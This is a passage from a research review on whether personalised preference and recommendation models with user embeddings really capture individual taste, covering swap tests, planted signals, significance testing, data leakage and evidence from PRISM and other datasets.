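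The same problem can affect models that compute an embedding from a user's history. Romanova and colleagues trained one version of their model with each user's history replaced by that of one similar user. No two users got the same replacement, so the model could use it as an ID. This version's accuracy was 78.9%, almost as high as the 79.4% of the model trained on the correct histories. When they gave it the users' own histories, accuracy fell to 76.1%. Accuracy may also have stayed high during the first test because the histories were similar, so the experiment doesn't prove that the model used them as IDs. An encoder can't learn IDs for people outside the training data, which is one reason to test it on unseen users.

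Swapping users' embeddings after training breaks the link between the person and the embedding, because the model can no longer adjust to the new assignment. Assigning a random user ID to each training example also breaks it. User 417's choices might then update row 982 of the embedding table in one example and row 35 in the next. Each row is trained on a random sample of all users' choices, so no row can represent a particular person.

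This second procedure also gives a good comparison for the utility gap, because the resulting population model has exactly as many parameters as the personalised one. Hooker and Mentch call the general technique "permute-and-relearn". The labels must be drawn separately for each example, because drawing one new label per user and keeping it throughout is just relabelling again.

### Planting a preference to check the test

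If both gaps are close to zero, people may not have stable individual tastes, or the method may be unable to find them. To check the method, researchers can add an artificial preference to the data and see whether the method finds it. They can also vary its strength to learn the weakest preference the method can detect.

*Reward Basis Decomposition* did this with its 60 simulated users. In one run, a single preference direction shared by all users predicted 52% of held-out choices, while each user's own fitted direction predicted 91%. Another user's direction was 33 points less accurate than the user's own. Both gaps were therefore large when users' preferences did differ. The true directions predicted every choice, so the fitted directions' errors on the other 9% came from the fitting.

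If a language model wrote a separate set of responses for each simulated user, with one tailored to that user, a single shared scorer could succeed by recognising the tailored responses, without any information about who was choosing. *Reward Basis Decomposition* avoids this by having all its simulated users judge the same pool of responses. It also holds out whole prompts from training, because otherwise the model could memorise which responses usually win.

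A random control checks for the opposite mistake, which is finding a preference where there is none. The same study randomly reversed half of the choices in two real datasets and retrained on them. Accuracy fell to about 50%, as expected when there is nothing to learn.

Recovering a planted signal shows only that the method can find preferences of that kind and strength. Real preferences may be weaker or depend on things the model can't represent. The simulated users in *Reward Basis Decomposition* never had to choose between responses they liked almost equally, because the study removed such pairs. The study also planted a signal in real responses from PRISM, which is a more realistic check.

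### An audit of six weighting methods in video recommenders

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues measured both gaps and used planted signals in *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?* (2026). They studied recommender systems that combine several kinds of content, such as a video's images, text and music. Developers often give each user separate weights for these kinds of content, on the theory that some people care more about how a video looks and others about its subject.

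The models in the audit score item $i$ for user $u$ as

$$\hat y_{ui} = p_u \cdot q_i + b_i + \sum_m w_{u,m}\, s_m$$

The first two terms are matrix factorisation without a user offset. The vector $p_u$ is the user's collaborative embedding, which the model learns from what the user watched. Each $s_m$ is a score based on one kind of content, and $w_{u,m}$ is the user's weight for that score. The comparison model replaces $w_{u,m}$ with a weight $w_m$ that is the same for all users.

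The comparison model is already personalised because it keeps each user's collaborative embedding. The audit therefore tests whether personal content weights add anything beyond that embedding, not whether user embeddings are useful in general.

Zheng and colleagues built six ways of producing the personal weights:

- **Free table:** a separate set of weights for each user.
- **Attention:** a small layer that calculates the weights from the collaborative embedding $p_u$.
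- **Hypernetwork:** a two-layer network that calculates the weights from $p_u$.
- **Low-rank:** a separate eight-number embedding for each user, which the model converts into weights.
- **Decoupled attention and decoupled hypernetwork:** versions of those two methods that use a separate private embedding instead of $p_u$.

All six start with the same weights for everyone, so any difference from the global model comes from training. The data came from three short-video services, with about 4,000, 27,000 and 100,000 users. The models were trained on how much of each video people watched. The main measure was how often a model correctly ordered two videos a user had seen. To measure the identifiability gap, Zheng and colleagues swapped weights between users with similar levels of activity and left $p_u$ in place.

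Adding content with a global weight improved accuracy by 1.9, 3.6 and 3.5 points on the three datasets. The table shows the effect of making the weights personal. Each cell gives the utility gap, then the identifiability gap, in percentage points.

| Method | Tsinghua ShortVideo | KuaiRand-27K | MicroLens-100K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free table | −0.21 / +0.12 | −0.44 / +0.13 | −0.13 / +0.11 |
| Attention | +0.44 / +1.20 | −0.69 / +4.64 | −1.25 / +1.29 |
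| Hypernetwork | −0.17 / +1.06 | +0.29 / +3.15 | −0.91 / +0.92 |
| Low-rank | −0.42 / +0.65 | −0.48 / +0.03 | −1.12 / +0.78 |
| Decoupled attention | −0.70 / +0.43 | −0.50 / +0.02 | −1.55 / +0.88 |
| Decoupled hypernetwork | −0.69 / +0.68 | +0.26 / +0.01 | −0.89 / +0.34 |

No method beat the global weight on all three datasets. The attention method on KuaiRand-27K shows the pattern from the 70-70-62 example in real data. It was 0.7 points less accurate than the global weight, but exchanging users' weights lowered accuracy by another 4.6 points, more than the 3.6-point gain from adding content.

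Zheng and colleagues suspected that swapping user embeddings caused a large drop in performance because the attention method uses the same vector, $p_u$, to determine both which videos the user likes and how much weight each kind of content gets. Training adjusts the two together, so another user's weights no longer fit the rest of the model. The decoupled version gives the weights their own embedding. On KuaiRand-27K, this reduced the drop from 4.64 points to 0.02, but the method still performed half a point worse than the global weight.

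The explanation is less complete for the other datasets. With another user's weights, the attention method lost 1.20 points on Tsinghua ShortVideo and 1.29 on MicroLens-100K. After decoupling, it still lost 0.43 and 0.88 points. Something else therefore caused part of its dependence on the right user's weights, but that dependence didn't make its predictions better than the global model's.

The decoupled hypernetwork shows the reverse pattern on KuaiRand-27K. It beat the global weight by 0.26 points, but swapping users' weights lowered its score by only 0.01 points. Zheng and colleagues attribute the gain to extra capacity rather than personalisation. The swap result supports this explanation, but extra capacity did not help in a separate experiment, in which they used a similar network to set the weights from each video's content instead of from the user. Accuracy fell by 2.8 and 3.8 points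 on two datasets and barely changed on KuaiRand-27K.

To check that the methods could find personal weights, Zheng and colleagues randomly chose a favourite kind of content for each user and increased its effect on the scores. They then measured how well the learned weights revealed the favourite, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the weakest planted preference (strength 0.25), this measure was 0.57 on Tsinghua ShortVideo and 0.64 on KuaiRand-27K. With the strongest (strength 1), it reached 0.89 and 1.00. The loss from swapping weights also grew, from 0.35 points to 3.0.

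The conclusion that the real data contain no personal signal at this scale goes somewhat too far. On MicroLens-100K, the weakest planted signal gave a result of 0.50, so the method missed it completely. The check used only the free table and one training run per signal strength. It also measured how well the weights revealed the favourite and how much a swap worsened performance, but neither shows how strong a preference must be to produce a positive utility gap.

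All six methods also used the same training settings, without separate tuning. Since the methods start out identical to the global model, a strong enough penalty on personal differences should keep them close to it. The negative utility gaps may therefore reflect overfitting as well as a lack of useful information. The data may also contribute, because watch time doesn't show whether the images or the text held the viewer's attention.

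Two further checks gave the same main result. On an Amazon dataset of baby products, all six methods did worse than the global weight on all three measures of accuracy. With a graph-based model in place of matrix factorisation, the attention method scored 0.4 points below the global weight, while swapping lowered the score by 0.8. Zheng and colleagues recommend that anyone who claims that personal weights are useful report a statistically significant utility gap on at least two independent datasets, along with the swap result and a planted-signal check.

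### Fitting embeddings on separate halves of a user's data

If an embedding represents a lasting taste, two separate samples of the same person's choices should produce similar embeddings. To test this, researchers can freeze the shared part of the model, divide each user's choices into two halves, fit an embedding to each half, and check whether the two embeddings resemble each other more than they resemble those of other users.

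Freezing the shared part matters because two separately trained models usually use different coordinates. *Orthogonal Low Rank Embedding Stabilization* (Zielnicki and Hsiao, 2025) compared user vectors from Netflix recommendation models trained on data from two weeks apart. The average cosine similarity between a user's two vectors was 0.013. Converting both sets to common coordinates, which didn't change either model's scores, raised it to 0.82, so most of the apparent instability came from the coordinates.

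Comparing predictions avoids much of this difficulty. *Reward Basis Decomposition* fitted its shared preference direction separately on two halves of the users in Community Alignment, a large dataset of choices between chatbot responses. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, but their scores for held-out pairs correlated at 0.92, and their accuracies were within 0.2 points of each other. This tests the shared part of the model rather than the stability of any one person's embedding.

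High similarity can be just as misleading. In the same study, user directions fitted on different training splits had an average cosine similarity of 0.86. The shared direction had the same similarity, because the personal deviations were so small that each user's direction was nearly the same as everyone else's. A better test removes the shared part, then compares how each half of a user's data changes the predictions.

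This test fits each embedding to only half the choices, so it understates the stability of an embedding fitted to all of them. If the values from the two halves have a correlation of $r$ across users, the usual estimate of stability for the full data is $2r/(1+r)$, so a correlation of 0.5 gives an estimate of 0.67.

Low stability in the predictions suggests that the user has made too few choices, has changed their mind, or has no consistent taste. High stability shows that the fitted pattern recurs, but it might recur because the user always asks about the same topics. Only the utility gap measures whether the pattern improves predictions.

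### How large a gap could arise by chance

A utility gap of one point means little if it comes from a few hundred choices. The sampling error depends on how often the personalised and population models make different predictions. A pair on which they agree adds nothing to the gap, because both are right or both are wrong. Each remaining pair adds +1 if the personalised model is right and −1 if the population model is right.

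Let $d$ be the share of pairs on which they disagree and $n$ the number of independent pairs. The variance for one pair is $d - U^2$, and $U^2$ is tiny when the gap is small, so the standard error is about

$$\mathrm{SE}(U) \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

With 10% disagreement and 1,000 pairs, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.10/1000} = 0.01$, or one percentage point. The 95% margin of error is about two points.

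Both models must make predictions for the same pairs, and the calculation must account for this. Treating two accuracies of 70% as independent would give a standard error of 2.0 points, twice as large as the paired calculation gives. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends a version of McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs on which the models disagree. If the personalised model is right on 60 of 100 such pairs and the population model on 40, McNemar's original statistic is $(60-40)^2/100 = 4$, just above the usual 5% threshold of 3.84.

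Small test sets often miss real improvements. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) calculates that when two models disagree on 10% of examples, the chance of detecting a true two-point gain is about 25% with 500 examples and nearly 80% with 2,000. Detecting a one-point gain with nearly 80% probability would require four times as many examples, or about 8,000. Swapping user embeddings often changes more than 10% of predictions, which makes the identifiability gap less precise. With 30% disagreement, the standard error for 1,000 pairs is 1.7 points.

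These figures assume that the pairs are independent, but pairs from the same user are not. An embedding that describes a user well will probably help on many of that user's pairs, and a bad one will hurt on many of them. If the 1,000 pairs come from 50 users with 20 pairs each, and the correlation between the contributions of two pairs from the same user is 0.1, the variance increases by a factor of $1 + 19 \times 0.1 = 2.9$ and the standard error rises from 1 point to 1.7.

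The remedy is to treat users as the units of the sample, by calculating standard errors clustered by user or by repeatedly resampling whole users. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the clustered formula for comparing two models:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_u \Big(\sum_{i \in u} (D_{ui} - \bar D)\Big)^2}$$

Here $D_{ui}$ is the contribution of user $u$'s pair $i$, which is +1, 0 or −1, and $\bar D$ is the average contribution. If a user's contributions tend to be above or below average together, they add up inside the brackets instead of cancelling. Miller tested language models on questions grouped by the passage they were about, and found clustered standard errors up to three times as large as the ordinary ones.

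Training adds more variation. When Romanova and colleagues repeated a training run with the same settings and random seed, accuracy changed from 74.5% to 73.5%, because some calculations on the hardware are not exactly repeatable. They therefore resample both training runs and users when estimating uncertainty. Zheng and colleagues' significance tests compare five training runs on the same users, so they account for variation in training but not in the sample of users.

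Even when the average gap is small, a few users might benefit a great deal. When Romanova and colleagues swapped each user's history for a random user's, the 10% of users with the largest effects accounted for 51% of the total effect, counting gains and losses alike. But each user had only about five test articles, so a single article could change a user's accuracy by 20 points. When they simulated users who all responded to the swap in the same way, the effect was almost equally concentrated. Identifying the users who benefit therefore takes many more test choices per user than estimating the average gap.

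## Effects that can be mistaken for personalisation

A model with user embeddings can beat its baseline, or lose accuracy when researchers swap the embeddings, without learning anything about users' tastes. Extra parameters and parts of the model that had adapted to each other probably caused some of these results in the video recommenders that Zheng and colleagues audited. Other possible causes are the subjects a user asks about, errors in preparing the data, overlap between training and test data, and chance.

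### A user's usual subjects

Romanova and colleagues designed their news experiment to find out how much of the apparent value of a user's history comes from its subject matter. Replacing a user's history with a random person's might also change the subject, for example from six articles about football to six about politics. If accuracy then drops, the cause could be the change of person or the change of subject.

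They therefore tried replacements closer to the original. One was the history of a similar user. Another was a composite of six articles with the same categories as the user's own six, but taken from other people, usually a different person for each article. They also tried removing the articles and giving the model only their category labels.

| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own history | 79.4% |
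| A composite with the same categories | 78.4% |
| A similar user's history | 75.8% |
| No history (hidden only at test time) | 74.5% |
| A random user's history | 69.2% |
| Only the labels from the user's own history | 76.7% |
| Only the labels from a random user's history | 68.0% |
| No history (a separate model trained without it) | 77.1% |

Using the user's own history gives a 2.3-point gain over the model trained without histories. The composite, which contains no articles from the user, gives more than half of that gain. The user's own history beats the composite by only 0.9 points, and under one of the two ways of calculating the margin of error, the difference could be zero.

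Replacing a user's labels with a random user's causes a loss of 8.7 points, which is 86% of the 10.1 points lost when the full histories are swapped. So a large identifiability gap can arise from a list of six categories.

The user's history helped mainly when it contained the correct answer, the test article's category. For the 850 test articles whose category was among the six in the user's history, accuracy was 9.7 points higher with the history shown than with it hidden. For the other 755, accuracy was 0.7 points lower with the history shown.

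All the test users in this dataset also appear in the training data, so Romanova and colleagues also trained on half of the users and tested on both halves. For users seen in training, their own history beat a similar user's by 3.2 points. For unseen users, the advantage was 0.65 points (95% interval −1.1 to 2.2). Giving unseen users a random user's history still lowered the score by 7.9 points. One explanation is that the model memorised which categories were common for each training user and uses the history to identify the user. The intervals for seen and unseen users overlap, though, and the experiment doesn't rule out an advantage of a point or two for new users.

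The system predicts categories rather than preferences, and an article's subject largely determines its category, so subject matter probably matters more here than it would in a preference model. Matching histories closely could also remove real differences in taste, if people who read about the same things tend to like the same things.

Romanova and colleagues' closest test to preferences used product ratings. The average error was 0.436 with the user's own history, 0.447 with the history hidden and 0.446 with a random user's history. These differences are no larger than the variation between training runs. In a small test on tagging films for unseen users, accuracy was 50.0% with their own history, 50.1% with a similar user's and 45.1% with none. Because a similar user's history worked just as well as the user's own, the gain of almost five points over no history does not by itself show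 personalisation.

### Users who write their own prompts

Conversation topics also differ between people in PRISM, which many studies of personalised preference models use. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked each participant to hold six conversations with chatbots: two about anything, two about something that mattered to them and two about something controversial. Participants wrote their own prompts, and some demographic groups raised certain topics more often than others, although every topic attracted a varied mix of people. Asking for three kinds of conversation probably made each person's prompts more diverse.

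Suppose one participant asks mostly about religion, and nearly everyone prefers neutral answers to religious questions. If the population model hasn't learned this, an embedding that favours neutral answers will improve predictions for this participant. The utility gap will be positive, and the embedding will seem to capture the participant's own taste for neutrality. A population model that made better use of the prompt would close the gap.

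Self-chosen prompts can also hide individual taste. If only one person asks about falconry, a population model can learn from the prompts alone how that person likes those questions answered. An embedding then adds little, even if the person's taste is unusual.

When only one person has judged the answers to a prompt, the data can't show whether other people would have chosen differently. Having several people judge the same answers solves this problem, but some of them will be judging answers to questions they would never have asked.

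### A formatting clue in LoRe's data

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* used the code that Bose and colleagues had released for LoRe as a baseline, and found a fault in how it prepared the PRISM data. The code stored each chosen response as plain text but stored the rejected responses as a list in the programming language Python. It then turned both into text for the language model. A chosen response might read

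`Paris is the capital of France.`

while a rejected one read

`['The capital is probably Paris.']`

In 151 of 12,999 conversation turns the list was empty, so the "rejected response" was just a pair of brackets.

A model could identify the chosen response by checking which one had no brackets. The test data had the same fault, so testing on held-out choices didn't reveal it. Formatting both responses the same way and dropping empty responses reduced LoRe's accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, the same as that of the original reward model without any training on PRISM.

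The 98% accuracy was implausible in itself. If people's errors are independent, a model can be that accurate only if people would repeat at least 96% of their choices, but PRISM's participants often gave very different scores to nearly identical exchanges.

Because of the formatting fault in the data, all of LoRe's shared scores came to measure formatting. Each user's weights add up to 1, so every user got the same result, whatever their individual preferences. Comparing LoRe with the untrained reward model would have made personalisation appear to add 39 points. A population model trained on the same faulty data should have done about as well as LoRe, and swapping users' weights should have made almost no difference.

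Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe was 71.0% accurate on PRISM for both seen and unseen users, compared with 64.0% and 61.0% for a population model. *Reward Basis Decomposition* reports, from private correspondence with them, that the fault affected these results. It isn't clear how, since the faulty code gave 98% when run for *Reward Basis Decomposition*, and the fault should have helped the population model too. But a gain of ten points for unseen users was surprising, given that LoRe had fewer than four choices from each of them on average. The reported fault is in the PRISM data, so LoRe's results on simulated users and Reddit TL;DR may be unaffected.

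The baseline in the released code was also faulty. The code was supposed to load the layer that produces the original reward model's score, but it loaded an internal layer and used one column of it. The baseline therefore scored responses along an essentially arbitrary direction and was easy to beat.

Errors in marking a model's answers can also distort comparisons. Romanova and colleagues found that their first marking script misread some answers from one version of their model, lowering its measured accuracy from 77.5% to 73.0%. The script marked another version correctly, at 83.75%, so the difference between the two looked larger than it was. If swapping histories had changed the format of the model's answers, the script could have misread them, and the resulting errors could have been mistaken for evidence of personalisation. To check for this, they measured how often the model gave a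 valid category label, which was more than 99% of the time with every kind of history in the table.

### The same responses in training and test

Datasets often contain several responses to each prompt. If researchers assign individual comparisons to the training and test sets at random, the same prompt and responses can end up in both. This problem also occurs outside personalisation. In the dataset for *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), a comparison of models that detect harmful answers, each question appears at least 16 times because 16 chatbots answered it. That study and *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting when models game their tasks, keep all examples that share a question or prompt in the same set.

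For a personalised model, the overlap can look like knowledge of a person's taste. Suppose a user ranks four responses to a prompt as A, B, C, D, from best to worst, which gives six pairs. If the test set contains A against C and the training set contains the other five pairs, the model can infer that A beats C because A beats B and B beats C. It could infer A against D and B against D in the same way. It couldn't infer the order of neighbours in the ranking, such as A and B, because both beat C and D. A model that memorised the five training pairs could therefore infer three of the six possible test pairs and guess the other three, for an average accuracy of 75%, without learning anything about what the user likes in general.

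If users rank the same four responses differently, only a personalised model can memorise all their rankings. The utility gap then partly reflects memorised judgements of these particular responses, which don't help with new ones.

When comparisons are split at random, the same responses can appear in both the training and test sets, which could give a trained model an advantage over an untrained baseline. The simulated dataset in *Reward Basis Decomposition*, for example, has 14,400 comparisons of 1,200 responses, so each response appears 24 times on average. If a random 20% of the comparisons went into the test set, practically every response in it would also be in the training set. Holding out whole prompts, as that study did, prevents this overlap.

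In PRISM, participants first rate responses from up to four chatbots, then continue the conversation with the one they rated highest. If the training set includes a later turn along with the conversation before it, that history can show which opening response won, even if the opening comparison is in the test set. Putting each conversation entirely in the training set or the test set avoids this.

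Some researchers split the data by user instead. In one experiment on PRISM and Community Alignment, *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) put all of a person's choices in either the training set or the test set, so that their preferences could not leak from training to test. A lookup table can't be tested this way because it has no row for a new user. Researchers can hold out whole prompts or conversations when testing on known users, and both people and prompts when testing on new ones. Shenfeld and colleagues used nearly the second method with simulated users, splitting the users and the pairs of responses separately.

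### Users who seem to benefit by chance

Even with clean data, some users will seem to benefit greatly from personalisation when nobody does. Suppose a personalised model and a population model are equally accurate for every user, and on 20% of pairs exactly one of them is right. With five test pairs per user, about 6% of users (60 in 1,000) would show a gain of at least 40 percentage points, and another 6% would show a loss that large. With 50 test pairs per user, practically no users would show a gain or loss of that size.

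One check on such results is Romanova and colleagues' simulation of users who all respond to a swap in the same way. It pools the results for all articles and randomly assigns each user as many as they really had. A second simulation assumes that the history makes no difference. For each article, it randomly decides whether to exchange the result for the user's own history with the result for a random user's history.

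In the second simulation, the effect was even more concentrated among a few users than in the real data, so noise alone can produce high concentration. The Gini coefficient was 0.791 in the simulation and 0.761 in the real data. This coefficient is 0 if the effect is the same size for every user and close to 1 if a few users account for nearly all of it.

There was some sign of real differences between users. The standard deviation of the effect across users was 0.323, compared with 0.294 in simulations where everyone responded in the same way. It was larger than in the simulations in all six training runs, and the difference was statistically significant in three.

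A learning system can also create convincing patterns by chance as it runs. *Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines HeartSteps, a trial of a mobile app that encourages people with high blood pressure to exercise. Five times a day, an algorithm decided whether to send each user a suggestion to be active. It learned separately for each user, basing its decisions on how many steps that user had taken after earlier suggestions.

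For 18 of the 63 users with enough data, the algorithm predicted a benefit from sending a suggestion at least 90% of the time or at most 10% of the time. It seemed to have learned what worked for them. To see whether this could happen by chance, Ghosh and colleagues fitted a model of each user's step counts and set the effect of suggestions to zero. They then used the model to simulate the whole trial 500 times, running the algorithm each time. In about 20% of these simulated trials, at least 18 users showed such a pattern.

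Consistent daily predictions can look more convincing than they are because each one builds on all the earlier data. A few lucky results early on can affect predictions for weeks, so the predictions from a consistent two-month period aren't independent pieces of evidence.

The direction of the pattern was more informative. For 17 of the 18 users, the algorithm consistently predicted that suggestions would help, and none of the 500 simulated trials had that many such users. When Ghosh and colleagues compared each user with simulations of that user, 13 of the 18 had patterns that rarely arose by chance.

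They also tested whether the algorithm had learned to respond to a user's circumstances. It seemed to have learned that suggestions worked better for some people when they had been using the app less. But only four of 43 users showed this pattern strongly, fewer than in simulations where app use made no difference. By contrast, 39 of 60 users showed a strong pattern related to how much their step counts had varied over the past week, far more than in any simulation.

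These results show that the algorithm learned something, but not that it learned how users differ. If suggestions help nearly everyone, an algorithm that learns this separately for each user will look successful, even though a single rule for all users would work as well. Most users' patterns for step-count variation also pointed in the same direction. Ghosh and colleagues' simulations assume no effect, so they can't distinguish a shared effect from individual ones. Making that distinction requires simulated users who all have the same effect, as in Romanova and colleagues' first simulation.

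Researchers could test whether gains from user embeddings are due to chance by replacing every real choice with one drawn at random from the population model's predicted probabilities. The simulated users would have no individual taste. Repeating the simulation many times, and refitting the embeddings each time, would show how many users seem to benefit by chance and how large their gains can be.

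## Evidence from choices between language model responses

User embeddings work well when simulated users have strong, opposing preferences. The evidence from real people's choices between chatbot responses is weaker, and the most direct test of the per-user part showed no measurable gain from it.

### PRISM and Community Alignment

Two public datasets supply most of the choices that researchers can link to individual people. PRISM contains 8,011 conversations between chatbots and about 1,500 people in 75 countries. Participants answered a survey about their background and what they want from a chatbot, and they scored the responses. Researchers turn these scores into pairwise choices. Community Alignment comes from a study with 15,000 participants in five countries, and it also records who chose which response.

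The datasets differ in how much data they have on each person. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* used 1,029 PRISM participants, with a median of 15 held-out pairs each (range 8 to 32). It also used 200 people from Community Alignment who had at least 50 usable pairs in English, with a median of 225 pairs each. Both counts overstate the number of separate decisions, because several pairs can come from the same conversation turn.

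### Planted length preferences in Reddit TL;DR

Some of the largest reported gains come from versions of the Reddit TL;DR dataset in which researchers replaced the annotators' real choices with rule-based labels. Li and colleagues tested P-RLHF on data relabelled so that some annotators always prefer the longer summary and others the shorter, and Chen and colleagues tested PAL on data relabelled in the same way. These experiments therefore test whether a method can recover preferences that researchers built into the data.

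| Method | Known users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Population model | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| P-RLHF (one embedding per user) | 91.0% | 55.3% |
| PAL, language model left unchanged | 79.5% | 74.7% |
| PAL, language model trained too | 92.8% | 91.6% |

The population model correctly predicted about 75% of choices for the users who preferred longer summaries and 25% for the others, while P-RLHF correctly predicted 89% and 94%. But the population model is a weak baseline, because about 69% of the known users' test choices favoured the longer summary. Always picking the longer one would have beaten the population model by nearly ten percentage points overall.

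The results for new users favor PAL because it had ten choices from each of them, while P-RLHF had none and used its generic embedding. Each new user also had one of only two possible preferences and always chose according to it, so very few choices were enough to identify that preference. PAL beat the other methods with as few as two choices per user.

### Eight methods compared

Dong and colleagues used real choices made by the five most active annotators in TL;DR, as well as the simulated users from P-SOUPS and Personal-LLM. The table gives the accuracy of eight methods with the largest amount of training data in the study.

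| Method | P-SOUPS | Personal-LLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | 51% | 62% | 65% |
| Population model | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| User ID in the prompt | 50% | 72% | 61% |
| Three similar past choices in the prompt | 48% | 51% | 49% |
| Network that reads past choices (GPO) | 51% | 81% | 59% |
| Variational Preference Learning (VPL) | 62% | 74% | 64% |
| Separate model for each user | 80% | 86% | 62% |
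| Learned user embedding (as in P-RLHF) | 86% | 88% | 68% |

The learned embedding did best on all three datasets. It beat the population model by 37 points on P-SOUPS, 14 on Personal-LLM and 4 on TL;DR. The gains were largest where the majority vote predicted individuals worst, but they did not always rise with the share of highly contested pairs. TL;DR has a larger share of these pairs than Personal-LLM but a much smaller gain, perhaps because some of its disagreement is noise.

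Writing the user's ID in the prompt failed on P-SOUPS. Accuracy was 51% with 1,000 training choices and 50% with 50,000. An ID identifies the user as precisely as a row in an embedding table does, so the model had the information it needed but didn't learn to use it.

The embedding also needed a lot of data. On TL;DR, it trailed the population model by two points with 1,000 training choices but led by six points with 10,000. On P-SOUPS, separate models reached 74% with 1,000 choices, while the embedding reached only 55%.

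Average accuracy doesn't show how well each method predicts unusual users' choices. One of the eight simulated users in Personal-LLM agrees with the majority on only a third of pairs. The population model predicted 35% of this user's choices, the learned embedding 57%, a separate model 71% and GPO 81%. The method with the best average accuracy was therefore far from the best for the user who most needed personalisation. VPL's accuracy was identical to the population model's for all eight users, which is what posterior collapse would produce.

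GPO was more useful for new users. On Personal-LLM, it predicted 83% of their choices after seeing 30 from each user, compared with 74% for the population model. With 100 choices from each, it reached 85%, as high as separate models trained on the full data. The model of the most similar known user predicted 73% to 75%.

The four-point gain on TL;DR is the only one in this comparison that comes from real people, but it is limited evidence because it rests on five annotators who had each made thousands of choices. The gain is only three points over the existing reward model, which also had no information about the annotators. Dong and colleagues give no margin of error for the gain and did not swap the annotators' embeddings. TL;DR also mixes summaries from several language models, so if the annotators judged different mixtures, their embeddings could have encoded that difference instead of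 their taste.

### Testing the responses people would receive

Some researchers instead test whether a personalised system writes better responses. On PRISM, Li and colleagues compared P-RLHF with a language model trained on everyone's choices. Both received participants' survey answers as text, so the comparison tests what the embedding adds. The P-RLHF version with an embedding for each user won 64% of 76 comparisons, and the best version, which mixed 100 shared embeddings, won 66%.

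These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. GPT-4o judged the responses by role-playing each participant, using their survey answers and some of their other feedback. Ties counted as wins for both sides, so two equally good systems would each score above 50%. Ten of the 20 participants in the test were not in the training data and had only the generic embedding, so any improvement in their responses could not have come from an embedding of their own.

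Li and colleagues also tried the embeddings without the survey answers. The win rate was 51% on the same 20 participants and 65% on a larger sample of 70, which suggests that such win rates are uncertain.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF with real users as judges. After making about ten choices each, participants preferred PReF's responses to GPT-4o's default responses 67% of the time. This is better evidence that people like the results, but the default responses weren't selected using a preference model, so part of PReF's advantage could come from steering towards what most people like. Repeating the test with average weights, or with another participant's weights, would separate this effect from that of personalization.

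### No measurable gain from personal weights

*Reward Basis Decomposition* represents each response as 4,096 numbers from an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward, which it leaves unchanged. It then learns a few shared scores and splits each user's weights on them into a population term and a personal deviation. Setting every deviation to zero after training leaves a population model, so comparing the two models isolates the effect of the deviations. Romanova and colleagues' news experiment showed that removing an input after training can exaggerate its value, so this comparison is more likely to overstate the benefit of personal deviations than to miss it.

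On Community Alignment, the original reward model correctly predicted 64% of held-out choices and the full personalised model 67%. Removing the per-user deviations changed accuracy by only −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points. The three-point gain therefore came from the shared weights, which also improved predictions by 2.9 points for people outside the training data. Comparing the full model only with the original reward model would have made the gain look like a benefit of personalisation.

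The study also ran LoRe after correcting the formatting fault in its data preparation. LoRe did about three points worse than the original reward model. It predicted 99.5% of the training choices but only 61% of the held-out ones, so it had largely memorised the training data. With a single shared score, which leaves little room for memorisation, LoRe nearly matched the original model.

The study tried nine strengths, from 0 to 16, for the penalty on deviations. The contribution of the deviations stayed within noise at every strength, including with no penalty (−0.0012 ± 0.0024), which suggests that the null result did not arise because the penalty kept them too small to help. A shortage of choices per user does not seem to explain the result either, since there was also no gain for the 141 users with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250.

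The study then trained the shared part on 140 people, froze it, and fitted a deviation for each of the other 60, who were treated as new users.

| Pairs from each new user | Shared weights only | With a personal deviation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

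The loss with five pairs is within the variation between training runs. But all four differences are negative, so there is no sign that using a new user's choices improved on the shared weights.

Replacing a user's weights with another person's made almost no difference on PRISM or Community Alignment, but it lowered accuracy for the synthetic users by 40 points on average. The results on real data differ from those for the video recommenders that Zheng and colleagues audited, some of which depended heavily on having the right user's weights. In *Reward Basis Decomposition*, the personal part barely affected accuracy either way.

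### Would the method have found individual taste?

The tests with synthetic users show that the method can find strong preferences, but the responses in those tests were written to differ on chosen qualities. The study therefore also added an artificial preference to PRISM's real response pairs. It picked one direction in the 4,096-number representation and replaced the existing difference between the two responses along it with one of known size. Two groups of users preferred opposite ends of this direction.

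With 15 pairs per user, the model's held-out accuracy rose from 54% without the planted direction to 83% with it. A direction fitted to each user predicted 88% of choices, compared with 57% for one direction shared by all users. The results were almost the same when the planted direction represented confidence or fluency instead of a random combination of numbers. PRISM's small number of choices per person therefore doesn't prevent the method from finding a preference of this kind.

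But the planted preference was very strong. The added difference was half as long as the median difference between two real responses. If real differences were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, a typical difference along any one direction would be $1/\sqrt{4096} = 1/64$ of the total length, and the planted one would be 32 times as large. This comparison is rough because real differences are not spread so evenly. The study reports no test with a weaker signal. It also had just two groups with exactly opposite tastes, which is much simpler than a population in which people differ in many small ways.

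### What the null result leaves open

The ±0.0019 on Community Alignment measures variation between training runs and between models with different numbers of shared scores, but not the uncertainty from testing on only about 9,000 pairs. If the models with and without deviations disagreed on 5% of those pairs, the 95% margin would be about half a percentage point, or somewhat more because pairs from the same person are not independent. An average gain of several points is therefore very unlikely, but a gain of a few tenths of a point is still possible.

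The average gain can also be small when a few people benefit a lot. If 10 of the 200 users gained ten points each and the others gained nothing, the average would rise by only half a point. Selecting the users with the most data might not find these ten, because people who make many choices don't necessarily have unusual tastes.

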